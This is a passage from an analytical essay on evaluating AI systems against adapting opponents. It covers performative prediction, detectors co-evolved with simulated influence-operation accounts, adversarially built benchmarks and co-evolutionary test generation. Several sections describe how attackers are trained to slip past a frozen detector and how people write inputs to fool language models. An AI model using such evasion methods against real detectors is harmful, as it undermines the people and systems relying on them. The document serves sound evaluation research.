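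For agents, the biggest problem may be the assumption that the world responds gradually. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the data often jump when a decision depends on whether a prediction passes a threshold. Suppose the agent asks for receipts whenever it estimates that at least half of the claims without one are fraudulent. Once it asks, fraudsters leave and only honest customers claim without a receipt. After retraining on these claims, the agent stops asking for receipts and the fraudsters return. This adapts an example by Perdomo and colleagues in which the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The shop might avoid the cycle by asking a random share of customers for receipts and adjusting the share slowly.

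### Does an arms race have to go on for ever?

*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) is much more pessimistic than the convergence theorem. It describes tasks with intelligent opponents as a "non-convergent arms race where every solution reshapes the problem". A defender has to protect every weak point, while an attacker needs only one and can switch to another as soon as the defender repairs it. Retraining on past attacks therefore can't prevent new kinds of attack.

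Perdomo and colleagues assume that $D(\theta)$ itself never changes, so the same model would produce the same data in January and in June. This rules out fraudsters inventing a new trick in March. Li assumes that fraudsters always have another trick worth trying. A shop could get some evidence on which assumption fits by bringing back an old agent for a few weeks. If the old pattern of fraud returned, a fixed $D(\theta)$ would be a reasonable description, but if new tricks appeared, Li's would fit better.

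Li's essay is conceptual and has no data of its own. It cites Dalvi and colleagues for the claim that such contests have no fixed equilibrium, but their paper only partly supports this. They prove that an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, always exists in a simple version of the game where every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible, but they leave the general case open. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, give conditions under which a related game has exactly one equilibrium. *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that there can be several and that, except in very restricted settings, it's hard to prove there is only one. Even where an equilibrium exists in theory, real spammers and filters may never reach it.

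Losses may stay limited even if tactics never settle. In the game by Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer gives up on a message when disguising it costs more than it would earn. Li lists spam classification among the tasks that AI handles well, although spammers have been adapting to filters for decades. The changes may also be partly predictable. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) found some predictability in how spam evolved alongside filters between January 2001 and July 2003. For a shop, how much fraudsters gain from each new story before the shop responds matters more than whether they keep inventing stories.

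### Detectors that train against their opponents

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) measured how well detectors cope with opponents who adapt. In an information operation, a state or another organization runs social media accounts that pose as ordinary users. Tian and Rizoiu used an archive of 20 such campaigns that Twitter disclosed between October 2018 and February 2021. They trained on 12 and kept eight for testing.

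The opponents in the experiment are simulated accounts, which are much simpler than agents with tools. For each post, a small model chooses the emotion, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, and a separate text model writes the words. After reading each post in an account's history, the detector can wait for more, flag the account or pass it as genuine.

Tian and Rizoiu set up ten contests between simulated accounts and a detector. Nine of them covered every combination of three starting points and three goals. At the start, the accounts either only copied real campaigns, had also trained to attract engagement, or had also practised evading a separate detector. Their goal was to evade detection, to attract engagement or both. In these nine contests, accounts and detector trained in turn, sometimes against stored versions from earlier rounds so that they wouldn't forget old tactics.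 In the tenth, accounts that copied real campaigns stayed fixed and only the detector learned.

Tian and Rizoiu then tested the accounts from each of the ten contests against the detectors from all ten, and ranked the groups of accounts by how often the detectors missed them. Finally, they trained a new detector on all ten groups. They started with the easiest group and added harder ones when the detector's errors were low enough or a time limit ran out. They trained it most on the groups it missed most often.

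They compared this full method with three alternatives: a static detector trained only on the archived campaigns, a detector that co-evolved only with accounts that were skilled at evasion from the start, and a detector trained on all ten groups in random order.

### Attacking a frozen detector

To compare the four detectors, Tian and Rizoiu froze each one and trained new accounts to evade it. Every attack had the same budget of 100 training updates. They ran attacks from all three starting points, with five runs for each. The table gives the share of simulated accounts that each detector missed. The first column is its worst result against the old accounts, before the fresh attack:

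| Detector | Old accounts, worst case | Fresh: copied campaigns | Fresh: trained for engagement | Fresh: practised in evasion | Fresh, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Co-evolved with one type | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| All groups, random order | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Full method | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

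All four detectors flagged between 10% and 13% of genuine accounts, so none got a low miss rate by flagging almost everyone. The gap between random order and the full method is also unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviations between runs are only 0.03 to 0.06.

The second row shows why a fresh attack is a better test than the score from training. This detector had trained with accounts that started out practised in evasion. It had learned to recognize that type, missing only 19% of the old ones, but fresh accounts that began by copying real campaigns got past it 64% of the time.

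A low miss rate during joint training can mean that the detector is good or that its opponent is poor. The opponent may have stopped improving, or the two may be cycling through the same tactics. A frozen detector can't adapt to its opponent, so a new attacker has time to look for its weaknesses. Giving every attacker the same budget keeps a detector from looking strong only because its attackers had less practice. Defences that pass a fixed set of attacks have often failed against attackers who could adapt to them. In this experiment, the static detector's worst miss rate rose from 46% to 81%, and some new attackers needed only about 14 updates to get past it more than half the time.

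The full method's 23% is not an upper limit. Another 100 updates might raise it. The fresh attackers also began from the same three starting points and controlled the same three features of a post as the accounts in training, whereas a real operator could buy old accounts or move to another platform. The full method's advantage is smaller on real data. On archived campaigns by operators that were absent from training, it had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.79 for IOHunter, an existing detector, and 0.62 for the static detector. Those operators weren't reacting to any of these detectors, and Tian and Rizoiu didn't run the fresh attack on IOHunter.

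In one respect, the fresh attack is harsher than reality, because its accounts only try to avoid detection, while real operators also want an audience. When Tian and Rizoiu rewarded accounts for engagement alone, those that had already trained for it learned to retweet quickly and emotionally, as the archived campaigns had. The static detector then caught them more reliably. A fraudster likewise has to get a refund, which rules out many disguises that would otherwise avoid detection. A shop that tests its agent this way should therefore count undetected attempts, successful thefts, and honest customers the agent turns away.

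## What is gained by choosing the tasks that models fail?

Tian and Rizoiu's fresh attackers searched for whatever a frozen detector would miss. Designers can build a whole test in a similar way. An *adaptive test* chooses new tasks based on how the tested agents performed, usually by keeping the ones they fail. This produces hard tasks quickly, and many of them are also hard for other models. But the score no longer estimates how often agents would succeed in use, and faulty tasks and chance failures accumulate unless somebody removes them. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer single questions, not from agents with tools.

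### People against a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to fool language models at natural language inference, the task of classifying whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. One passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A writer added the statement that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model wrongly classified it as following from the passage.

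Each writer received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a statement that fit the label. The writer saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. Only examples that fooled the model and passed this check could enter the test set. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and writers tried to fool that one.

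| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, with more training data |
| Examples that fooled it and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per verified example | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s |

The small rise in round 3 comes from new kinds of passage, such as news and fiction. The share fell again, to 6.9%, on Wikipedia passages, which were the only kind in the first two rounds.

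*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public website for this procedure. The site's first four tasks were inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. For a fourth round of inference, writers tested their examples against two models with different architectures, so that the examples wouldn't fit the weaknesses of just one.

The designers had hoped for a test that would keep changing, but its early rounds soon became a fixed test. *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes Dynabench's model-scoring service, lists the three Adversarial NLI rounds next to two older static datasets. *Dynatask* (2022) opened the site to outside groups, but at least one used only the leaderboard and scoring and collected no new examples there. Human effort was the main obstacle. Better models are harder to fool, so each useful example takes longer to find, and every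 new round needs more writers and checkers.

### Why progress can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, ask whether repeatedly adding the tasks that models fail to the data makes models better indefinitely. In their basic setup, developers train a model with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on the current data, and annotators then find every task in the world that it gets wrong. The next dataset mixes the original data with the failures of every model so far, in equal parts. At the end, the models' predictions are combined by vote.

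Three rounds help a lot. Suppose the original data are representative. The first model errs on at most $\varepsilon$ of them. Half of the second dataset consists of those errors, so a second model that errs on at most $\varepsilon$ of the whole errs on at most $2\varepsilon$ of that half. Both models are therefore wrong together on at most $2\varepsilon^2$ of the original tasks. The third dataset has three parts, and the third model errs on at most $3\varepsilon$ of each. It shares at most $3\varepsilon^2$ of the tasks with the first model's errors and, since the second model may err on $2\varepsilon$ of the original tasks, at most $6\varepsilon^2$ with the second's. A majority vote fails only if two models are wrong, so its error is at most

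$$2\varepsilon^2 + 3\varepsilon^2 + 6\varepsilon^2 = 11\varepsilon^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this is 0.11%.

After that, the guarantee stops improving. Shirali and colleagues construct cases in which the vote still errs on at least $\varepsilon^2/8$ of tasks after any number of rounds. This happens because later models can repeat failures that earlier models had learned to avoid. After ten rounds of adding failures, for example, the dataset has eleven equal parts, so a model with 1% error overall could be wrong on 11% of any one part.

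They conclude that there is no provable benefit beyond three rounds. This conclusion is about worst cases and concerns the order of magnitude. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the two bounds are 0.11% and 0.00125%, so a fourth round might still help considerably in practice. However, in their simulations with small models on two standard datasets, the error levelled off above zero even though zero was attainable, and runs that began badly stayed bad.

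The theory also covers a *hierarchical* design, which replaces each single model with the majority vote of a complete three-round process and repeats this three times. The error falls to the order of $\varepsilon^3$. When $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, leaving constants aside. This design needs nine rounds of annotation instead of three, and a third level would need 27. The rounds have to run one after another, because separate teams might find the same weaknesses.

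*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes the longest real experiment that Shirali and colleagues knew of. People wrote inference examples over 20 rounds, some with a model to fool and some without. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test than models trained on the others. This is good evidence for collecting failures as training data, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came after round three.

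Choosing the tasks that models fail also concentrates the tasks with wrong labels. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no tasks have their answer key set by a coin toss. A model that errs on 1% of the sound tasks fails about ten of them, and it also fails about ten of the 20 random ones. Half of the collected failures are then worthless, although only 2% of the tasks were. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of random labels exceeds $\varepsilon$, randomly labelled tasks can take up a substantial part of the dataset for many rounds. Similarly, most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's model kept failing turned out to be faulty.

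These theorems all concern whether the process leads to better models for a single, fixed population of tasks. They don't cover drift or what a score on the collected failures means.

### Is the test fair to the model it targets?

A test made of one model's failures is unfair to that model. BERT scored 0% on the first round of Adversarial NLI because the round was made of examples BERT had got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, scored 47.6%. On SNLI, one of those datasets, the two models scored nearly the same, with BERT at 91.3% and RoBERTa at 92.6%.

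The disadvantage can survive retraining. Nie and colleagues trained three types of model on identical data, including all three adversarial rounds, and got these accuracies (%):

| | Ordinary test (SNLI) | Round 1, against BERT | Round 2, against RoBERTa | Round 3, against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 91.8 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

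RoBERTa was the best model on the ordinary test and on round 1, where it led BERT by 16 points. On the rounds where writers had tried to fool RoBERTa, its lead over BERT shrank to less than a point and XLNet overtook it. Later rounds were harder for every model, which may have narrowed the gaps between them, but that wouldn't explain the change in ranking. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in smaller experiments with Adversarial NLI and a question-answering set. Targeting a stronger model made the test harder for every model, but hardest for the target.

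So adversarial selection finds both tasks that are hard for models in general and tasks that exploit one model's particular weaknesses. Rounds 2 and 3 were also hard for XLNet, even though nobody had targeted it. Comparing models on such a test is reasonable if none of them were used to select the tasks, or if all of them were used equally.

The other complaint is that such tasks don't resemble real use. Kiela and colleagues reply that the worst case matters more than the average for systems that people rely on. This is persuasive for a shop's fraud checks, because fraudsters look for the worst case themselves, but less so for ordinary returns, where the shop mainly wants to know how many requests will go wrong. One way to keep the tasks realistic is to start from real text. In Dynabench's sentiment project, writers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than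 writers who started from scratch.

### Failures that happen by chance

Agents add a difficulty that a classifier with fixed answers doesn't have, because the same agent may fail a task today and complete it tomorrow. Suppose a test designer has 1,000 tasks. The agent fails 900 easy ones with probability 0.1 and 100 hard ones with probability 0.9, so its true success rate is 82%. The designer runs each task once and keeps the failures:

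$$900 \times 0.1 + 100 \times 0.9 = 90 + 90 = 180.$$

Half of the "hard" test consists of easy tasks on which the agent was unlucky. If the same agent takes this test, it will succeed on about 50% of the tasks, up from zero in the runs used to select them. A careless reader could mistake this for a large improvement. A second agent of the same ability would also score about 50% and seem far better than the first.

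Keeping only the tasks that the agent fails three times in a row largely solves the problem:

$$900 \times 0.1^3 + 100 \times 0.9^3 = 0.9 + 72.9 \approx 74.$$

Nearly all of these tasks are hard, and the agent will succeed on only about 11% of them in a new run. The designer loses 27 of the 100 hard tasks but needs few extra runs, because only failed tasks have to be run again. The total is $1{,}000 + 180 + 90 = 1{,}270$ runs. Whatever the filter, the designer should report the score from new runs, not from the runs used to select the tasks.

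But repetition doesn't remove faulty tasks, because an agent fails an impossible task every time. If 20 of the 100 hard tasks are impossible, all 20 pass the filter, along with about 58 other hard tasks and one easy one. A quarter of the finished test is then faulty, compared with 2% of the original tasks. A strict filter for difficulty therefore needs an equally strict check that the tasks are valid.

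### Looking for weaknesses that models share

More recent systems have language models write the tasks. ArenaBencher, by Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ArenaBencher*, rewrites existing benchmarks and tries to avoid targeting any single model:

1. GPT-4o describes the ability that a question tests, such as arithmetic in several steps.
2. It writes five new versions with answers. GPT-4o also acts as judge and discards versions that have a wrong answer or test something else.
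3. Three models, drawn from a pool of six, attempt each remaining version. ArenaBencher averages their *loss*, which is higher the worse a model does.
4. The three versions with the highest average loss become examples for the next attempt. After three such cycles, the hardest version replaces the original question.

The new questions were much harder. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the best model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 58.6%, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.1% to 26.4%. Every model also became less accurate on a set of commonsense questions and complied with harmful requests more often.

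Three experts checked 100 of the rewritten arithmetic problems and judged 96 to be correct and 95 to test the original ability. One bad rewrite left out a time limit needed to solve it. Errors in roughly 4% of problems can't account for a fall of 30 points. The arithmetic problems therefore seem sound and hard, though Liu and colleagues report no human check of the other two sets.

In the default setting, the new tests separated models less well on all three sets, although Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that the tests separate models better. Separability, which they measure as the models' average distance from the mean accuracy, fell from 15.2 to 12.2 points on GSM8K. They also want a test to be "fair", and define fairness as 100 minus the average distance from the mean failure rate. Because a failure rate is 100% minus an accuracy, the two distances are identical. Fairness and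 separability therefore always add up to 100, so a test can't improve on both.

It is less clear whether the questions are hard for models that didn't select them, because Liu and colleagues tested only the six models in the pool. A variant with one scoring model per question instead of three gives some indirect evidence. In it, each model made the final choice for about a sixth of the questions. Even if Qwen3-4B-I, the best of the six, had failed every question it chose and done as well as before on the rest, it would have lost only 15 points. It lost 26, so questions chosen by other models must have been hard for it too. The rewriting itself may be the cause, though, since the study didn't compare these rewrites with ones picked at random.

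### A teacher, an orchestrator and a student

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether new tasks stay hard for other models. Language models play three roles. A *teacher* writes a problem, an *orchestrator* checks that it is clear and has one right answer, and a *student* tries to solve it. If the student succeeds, the orchestrator studies the student's explanation and advises the teacher on how to make the problem harder. If the student fails, the problem enters the test. The student doesn't learn between problems, so only the test adapts.

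In most of the problems, the task is to find the part of a short text that doesn't fit. In one, a sentence about photosynthesis appears in a paragraph on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In the harder version, the odd sentence is about social conformity. This sentence is harder to spot, but it's also easier to argue that it belongs.

Yoa and colleagues built four tests of 700 problems, each with one model in all three roles. Afterwards, they gave the tests to 12 models, including the four that had built them. The table shows accuracy (%) for those four:

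| Builder | Builder on the starting problems | Builder on the final problems | The other three builders on the final problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.3 | 72.4 | 71.9–72.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.4 | 44.3 | 43.6–47.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.9 | 63.3 | 61.9–64.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4 | 51.4 | 44.0–57.7 |

The final problems were about as hard for the other models as for the one that had selected them, so the selecting model had no clear disadvantage, unlike BERT in Adversarial NLI. Accuracy fell by about 28 points on average across all 12 models and four tests (the paper's text gives 37.3, which doesn't match its table).

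The builders solved between 44% and 72% of these problems on a second attempt, even though they were supposed to have failed them. Some of the original failures were probably due to chance, since a single failure was enough for a problem to enter the test. The system also kept some problems that the student had never failed, when it reached the maximum number of attempts or the teacher couldn't produce a valid harder version. We don't know how many of these there were, so we can't say how large the selection error is.

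The validity check is also weaker than ArenaBencher's, since its evidence comes from language models. As a reviewer, GPT-4o approved 87% of the problems made with the orchestrator and 38% of those made after Yoa and colleagues removed it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash approved at least 99% in both cases, so a model's approval can be very weak evidence that a problem is valid. In its instructions for harder problems, the orchestrator is also told to be lenient about minor imperfections.

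Some of the low scores may be due to errors in the answer key. One type of problem asks whether the sentences of a paragraph are in a coherent order, so guessing would be right about half the time. On the problems of this type that Gemini 2.0 Flash built, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each scored 6% and Gemini itself scored 3%. Models from three developers therefore gave the same answer almost every time, and it differed from the key. The models may share a blind spot, which would be valuable to discover, or the key may be wrong. A few people could find out by checking those 100 problems by hand.

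## How do tests and solvers co-evolve, and how does it go wrong?

In an adaptive test like the one by Yoa and colleagues, only the tasks change. In a *co-evolving test*, the *solvers* (anything that attempts the tests, from a short program to an agent) change too. New tasks target the weaknesses of the current solvers, and new solvers learn to pass the current tasks. Researchers have built such systems since at least 1990, mostly for small problems where they could check the results exactly. Co-evolution can produce good solvers with few tests. But it can run for hundreds of rounds without improving the tasks or the solvers, and the scores inside the system often don't show this.

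### Sorting networks and their parasites

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) looked for short sorting networks, which are fixed lists of steps for putting numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. In 1962, Bose and Nelson published a method that sorts 16 numbers in 65 steps and conjectured that this was the minimum. By 1969, the record was down to 60.

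Hillis simulated the evolution of 65,536 networks, each with its own place on a grid. They all began with the same 32 steps, which most of the best networks known share, and the rest were random. In each generation, the computer scored every network on a sample of inputs and discarded the worse half. It then combined the steps of neighbouring survivors and made a few random changes. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 steps.

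Hillis saw two reasons for the slow progress. Once a population had a reasonable network, that network was hard to improve without first making it worse. And after a few generations, almost all networks passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer showed which networks were better.

Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. Every place on the grid now held a network and a set of 10 to 20 inputs, which he called a parasite. The network's score depended on how many of these inputs it sorted correctly, and the parasite's score was the number the network got wrong. When a flawed network became common, inputs that exposed its flaw spread as well, so the network couldn't take over the population. With parasites, the best network had 61 steps, four fewer than without them and one more than the record.

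Hillis called the results preliminary. He reported the best network from each method, but not how many runs he made. He also tried varying the tests without evolving them but gave no results, so part of the gain may have come just from varying the tests. The 61-step network is still solid evidence, because anyone can check it without the parasites. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any other sequence, so $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ inputs are enough for a complete test.

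### A table of solvers and tests

Hillis's scoring rules became the usual ones. According to *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces*, a solver's fitness is proportional to the number of tests it passes, and a test's fitness to the number of solvers that fail it. Here is a small example:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | pass | fail | pass | fail | 2 |
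| Solver B | pass | fail | fail | pass | 2 |
| Solver C | pass | fail | fail | pass | 2 |
| Solvers that fail | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

All three solvers are tied. Tests 1 and 2 don't distinguish between them, because all three pass test 1 and none passes test 2. If we add two tests that resemble test 4, B leads A four to two, but if the two resemble test 3 instead, A leads by the same score. So the ranking of A and B depends only on the mix of tests.

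Test 2 has the highest fitness, but we learn nothing about the solvers from it. It might be impossible to pass, for example if it requires a refund that none of the shop's tools can make.

Suppose we keep only the two fittest tests, 2 and 3. A passes one of them, and B and C pass neither, so only A survives. The system can no longer pass test 4, and it has also dropped that test, which would have shown the loss. This is *forgetting*, which also limits progress in Shirali and colleagues' theory of dynamic benchmarks.

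The next generation consists of copies of A, which all pass test 3 and fail test 2. Their scores are identical, so there is no basis for selecting one over another. This is called *disengagement*, and in this example it happened in one round.

### Going round in circles

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied *cycling* with simple number games. In one game, each player is a pair of numbers. Two players compare only the number on which they are closest, and the higher one wins. Take three players:

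- P is (6, 8).
- Q is (2, 9).
- R is (3, 6).

Q beats P 9 to 8 on the second number, where they are closest. R beats Q 3 to 2 on the first number. If we replace the champion whenever another player beats it, the title passes from P to Q to R. Each change looks like progress, but R is lower than P on both numbers. P beats R, so the cycle can begin again.

Watson and Pollack distinguish a player's perceived performance, measured against its current opponents, from its performance on an external measure. Here the external measure is the size of the numbers. A researcher who saw only wins and losses would have no external measure. The spammer and the filter in the game by Dalvi and colleagues cycled in a similar way.

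Bader-Natal and Pollack's *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* gives examples of one algorithm failing in different ways on the same intransitive game, by locking in, continuing to vary or disengaging. A single good run is therefore weak evidence that a co-evolving system is reliable.

*Narrow specialisation* can happen without a cycle. In a game called compare-on-one, solvers and tests are both lists of numbers. A solver passes a test if its number is at least as high as the test's in the position where the test's number is highest. If every test has its highest number in the first position, solvers need to improve only there. Their other numbers can fall without affecting their scores.

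### When one side always wins

In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock studied disengagement with an even simpler game. Each of 25 solvers is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and its strength is the number of ones. The 25 opponents have an advantage because each has two strings, and its strength is the number of positions where either string has a one. All strings start with only zeros. Players meet random opponents, the stronger one wins, and the more successful players have more offspring, with random changes to 5% of positions.

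When the opponents' fitness depended on how often they won, both sides improved quickly at first, but then the opponents began to win every game. From about generation 75 to 450, all players on a side had the same score, so nothing counteracted the random changes. The solvers drifted towards 50 ones, the average for a random string, and the opponents towards 75. With three strings per opponent, the sides disengaged almost immediately and stayed disengaged.

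Disengagement can thus undo earlier progress. In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) stress that populations near the optimum are likely to get worse during disengagement. They also point out that the usual remedies for other co-evolutionary problems, including a "hall of fame" of past champions, seldom address disengagement.

Cartlidge and Bullock's own remedy is to make the opponents less severe. An opponent's fitness is highest when solvers win 25% of their games against it, and falls if they win more or less often. In the game with three strings, this kept the sides engaged in every run, and even the opponents became stronger than under the harsher rule. Cartlidge and Bullock picked the published graphs by hand, though they describe them as typical. Colombano, Lohn and Stassinopoulos use a similar rule that rewards only problems whose difficulty matches the solvers'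 competence.

In the table above, a 25% target would favour test 3, which one solver in three passes, over test 2. But a pass rate doesn't show whether a test distinguishes between solvers. If every solver has the same 25% chance of passing a test, that test gets the maximum reward but doesn't show which solver is better. Another option is to use *regret*, the gap between what a solver achieved and what it could have achieved.

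### Valuing tests for the distinctions they make

A more direct approach rewards tests that separate solvers. Let $G(a,e)$ be 1 if solver $a$ passes test $e$ and 0 if it fails. Test $e$ makes the *distinction* "$a$ above $b$" if $G(a,e) > G(b,e)$. In the table, test 3 puts A above B and C, while test 4 puts B and C above A. Tests 1 and 2 make no distinctions, so they get no reward.

We then need a way to compare solvers that doesn't depend on how many tests of each kind there are. *Pareto comparison* ranks $a$ above $b$ only if $a$ does at least as well on every test and better on at least one, in which case $a$ *dominates* $b$. Neither A nor B dominates the other, and adding a hundred copies of test 4 wouldn't change that. A shop choosing between them still needs to know how often each kind of task comes up.

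de Jong and Pollack (2004), in *Ideal evaluation from coevolution*, prove that this method can in principle be exactly right. They assume that solvers have some underlying abilities that nobody can observe directly, say order tracking and refund handling. The ideal evaluation would be a Pareto comparison of those abilities. A limited set of tests can reproduce it if the set is *complete* for the solvers in question. This means that whenever some possible test would put $a$ above $b$, a test in the set does so too.

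A complete set of tests can be fairly small. It needs at most one test for each ordered pair of solvers to be distinguished, or $n(n-1)$ tests for $n$ solvers. That is six tests for three solvers and 2,450 for 50. Since one test can make many distinctions, the real number may be much lower.

The proof, which also appears in a shorter paper by de Jong and Pollack, *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, relies on what they call the interaction requirement. Write $a_i$ for solver $a$'s level of ability $i$. For any two solvers,

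$$a_i > b_i \text{ for some ability } i \iff G(a,e) > G(b,e) \text{ for some possible test } e.$$

Suppose $a$ dominates $b$ on a complete set of tests, meaning that $a$ does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. If $b$ were better than $a$ at some ability, some possible test would show it, so a test in the set would show it too, which contradicts the assumption. So $b$ isn't better at any ability. Since $a$ did better on at least one test, it must be better at some ability, so $a$ also dominates $b$ on the underlying abilities. The same reasoning works in the other direction.

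De Jong and Pollack compared their algorithm, DELPHI, with other methods on a version of compare-on-one with five numbers per player. They deliberately made it hard, with 86% of the random changes that raised one number also lowering another, usually by more. DELPHI replaces a solver only with one that dominates it, and a test only with a modified copy that makes all the same distinctions and at least one more. Over 100 runs, only DELPHI and a close variant steadily improved all five numbers. Under the other methods, the solvers specialised and got worse at whatever the tests didn't cover.

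Many tests may measure only a few underlying abilities. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* (de Jong) gives an example from a tiny version of Nim, with one row of one match and one of three. The second player has nine distinct strategies once those with identical results are merged, and two dimensions are enough to describe how all nine do against every strategy of the first player. It would be useful to know whether hundreds of agent tasks could be reduced in this way.

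### What the ideal evaluation result assumes

The theorem assumes that no test shows a false advantage. Faulty tasks violate this assumption. For example, some SWE-bench tasks reward an agent for remembering a function name that the task doesn't disclose. A method that looks for tests that distinguish between agents would keep these tasks, perhaps permanently.

Chance results are just as damaging. Suppose two identical agents each have a 50% chance of success on each of 20 tasks. If each agent attempts every task once, there is a 99% chance that each beats the other on at least one task. A naive Pareto comparison would make them look like agents with different strengths. Repeated runs reduce the problem but multiply the compute needed.

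A set of tests is also complete only for the solvers it was made for. A, B and C all pass Test 1, so it doesn't distinguish between them, but it would if a new version of A failed it. A shop that dropped every task its agents could already do would have no way of noticing when an upgrade made an agent fail one of those tasks.

Finally, a complete set of tests may be small but hard to find. De Jong and Pollack's guarantee of finding one holds only in the limit, and only if the search can generate every possible test and keeps any that makes a new distinction. In practice, a tester can count the distinctions found so far but usually can't tell how many are missing.

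### Programs that fight in a shared memory

*Archives* are a simpler protection against forgetting. The system stores past opponents and makes each new solver face them. Tian and Rizoiu did this by training their detectors against accounts from earlier rounds.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by having a language model write programs for Core War. In this 1984 game, programs called warriors fight in a simulated computer's memory, and each tries to be the last one running. A warrior can crash an opponent, for instance, by writing a fatal instruction where the opponent is about to read. Warriors can overwrite any part of the memory, including their own code, so a small change to a program can completely change the outcome.

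Each run starts with one warrior. In every round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini proposes many modified programs, and the simulator measures how well each one fights the champions of earlier rounds. The best one becomes the new champion. Old champions never change, so each winning solver becomes a fixed test for its successors. Within a round, the system keeps the best program for each style of play, defined by how many parallel processes a program starts and how much memory it uses. Results were worse when Kumar and colleagues removed this step, which protects diversity.

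They first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people:

| Warriors | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One written by the model in a single attempt | Human warriors it beats, on average | 1.7% |
| Best of eight attempts | Human warriors that at least one beats | 22.1% |
| Evolved, one for each human warrior | Human warriors that at least one beats | 89.1% |
| Evolved, one for each human warrior | Human warriors that at least one beats or ties with | 96.3% |
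| One evolved warrior | Human warriors it beats or ties with, on average | 27.9% |

The specialists did well as a group because each human warrior faced one that had evolved to beat it. A single specialist was usually ineffective against other opponents. A shop would similarly overestimate its current agent if it counted a task as solved whenever any of its past agents could do it.

Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds starting from each of 96 human warriors. They measured a champion's *generality* as the share of 317 human warriors that it beats or ties. Average generality rose over the rounds, whether new warriors faced only the latest champion or earlier ones too. One of the best warriors beat 80.1% of the human ones, but the researchers selected it as an example, so it isn't typical.

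Generality is good evidence of real improvement, because nearly all of the human warriors were not used in a given run. Kumar and colleagues don't say whether the 96 starting warriors were among the 317, but each run used only one of them, so any overlap could hardly affect the result. The cause of the improvement is less clear. Later champions came from more rounds of search as well as from changing opponents, and the paper reports no run with the same total amount of search against one fixed opponent, which would separate the two.

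Champions from different runs also became more alike in their results against each human opponent, though not in their code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to eyes, which evolved separately in mammals and insects. The effect is weak and visible only across many runs, and part of it may arise simply because high win rates force results to overlap. Two warriors that each beat 90% of the same opponents must have the same result against at least 80% of them, whereas two that each beat half might agree on none.

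The archive reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted groups of three champions in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$. They found 77% fewer such groups when new warriors faced up to ten past champions instead of one. This is close to what the warriors were trained to do. If every champion beat all earlier ones, no such group could exist, because the latest of the three would have beaten the other two. The drop therefore shows that training against the archive worked as intended, but not that the warriors became better at anything outside it.

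Archives also make the system slower to respond to new strategies. In round 100, the newest champion is one of 100 opponents, so a new strategy has little influence on which program wins.

### From small games to agents

The solver-test table works for agents without much change. A developer can list several agent versions against a set of tasks, see which tasks separate them, and watch for growth in the number of tasks that every version passes or every version fails. Agents also need an outside check, as the solvers in the earlier studies did. Hillis could use all 65,536 inputs, and Kumar and colleagues used 317 human-written warriors. A shop could set aside a sample of real customer requests and keep it hidden from the agents and from the people or programs that write the tasks.

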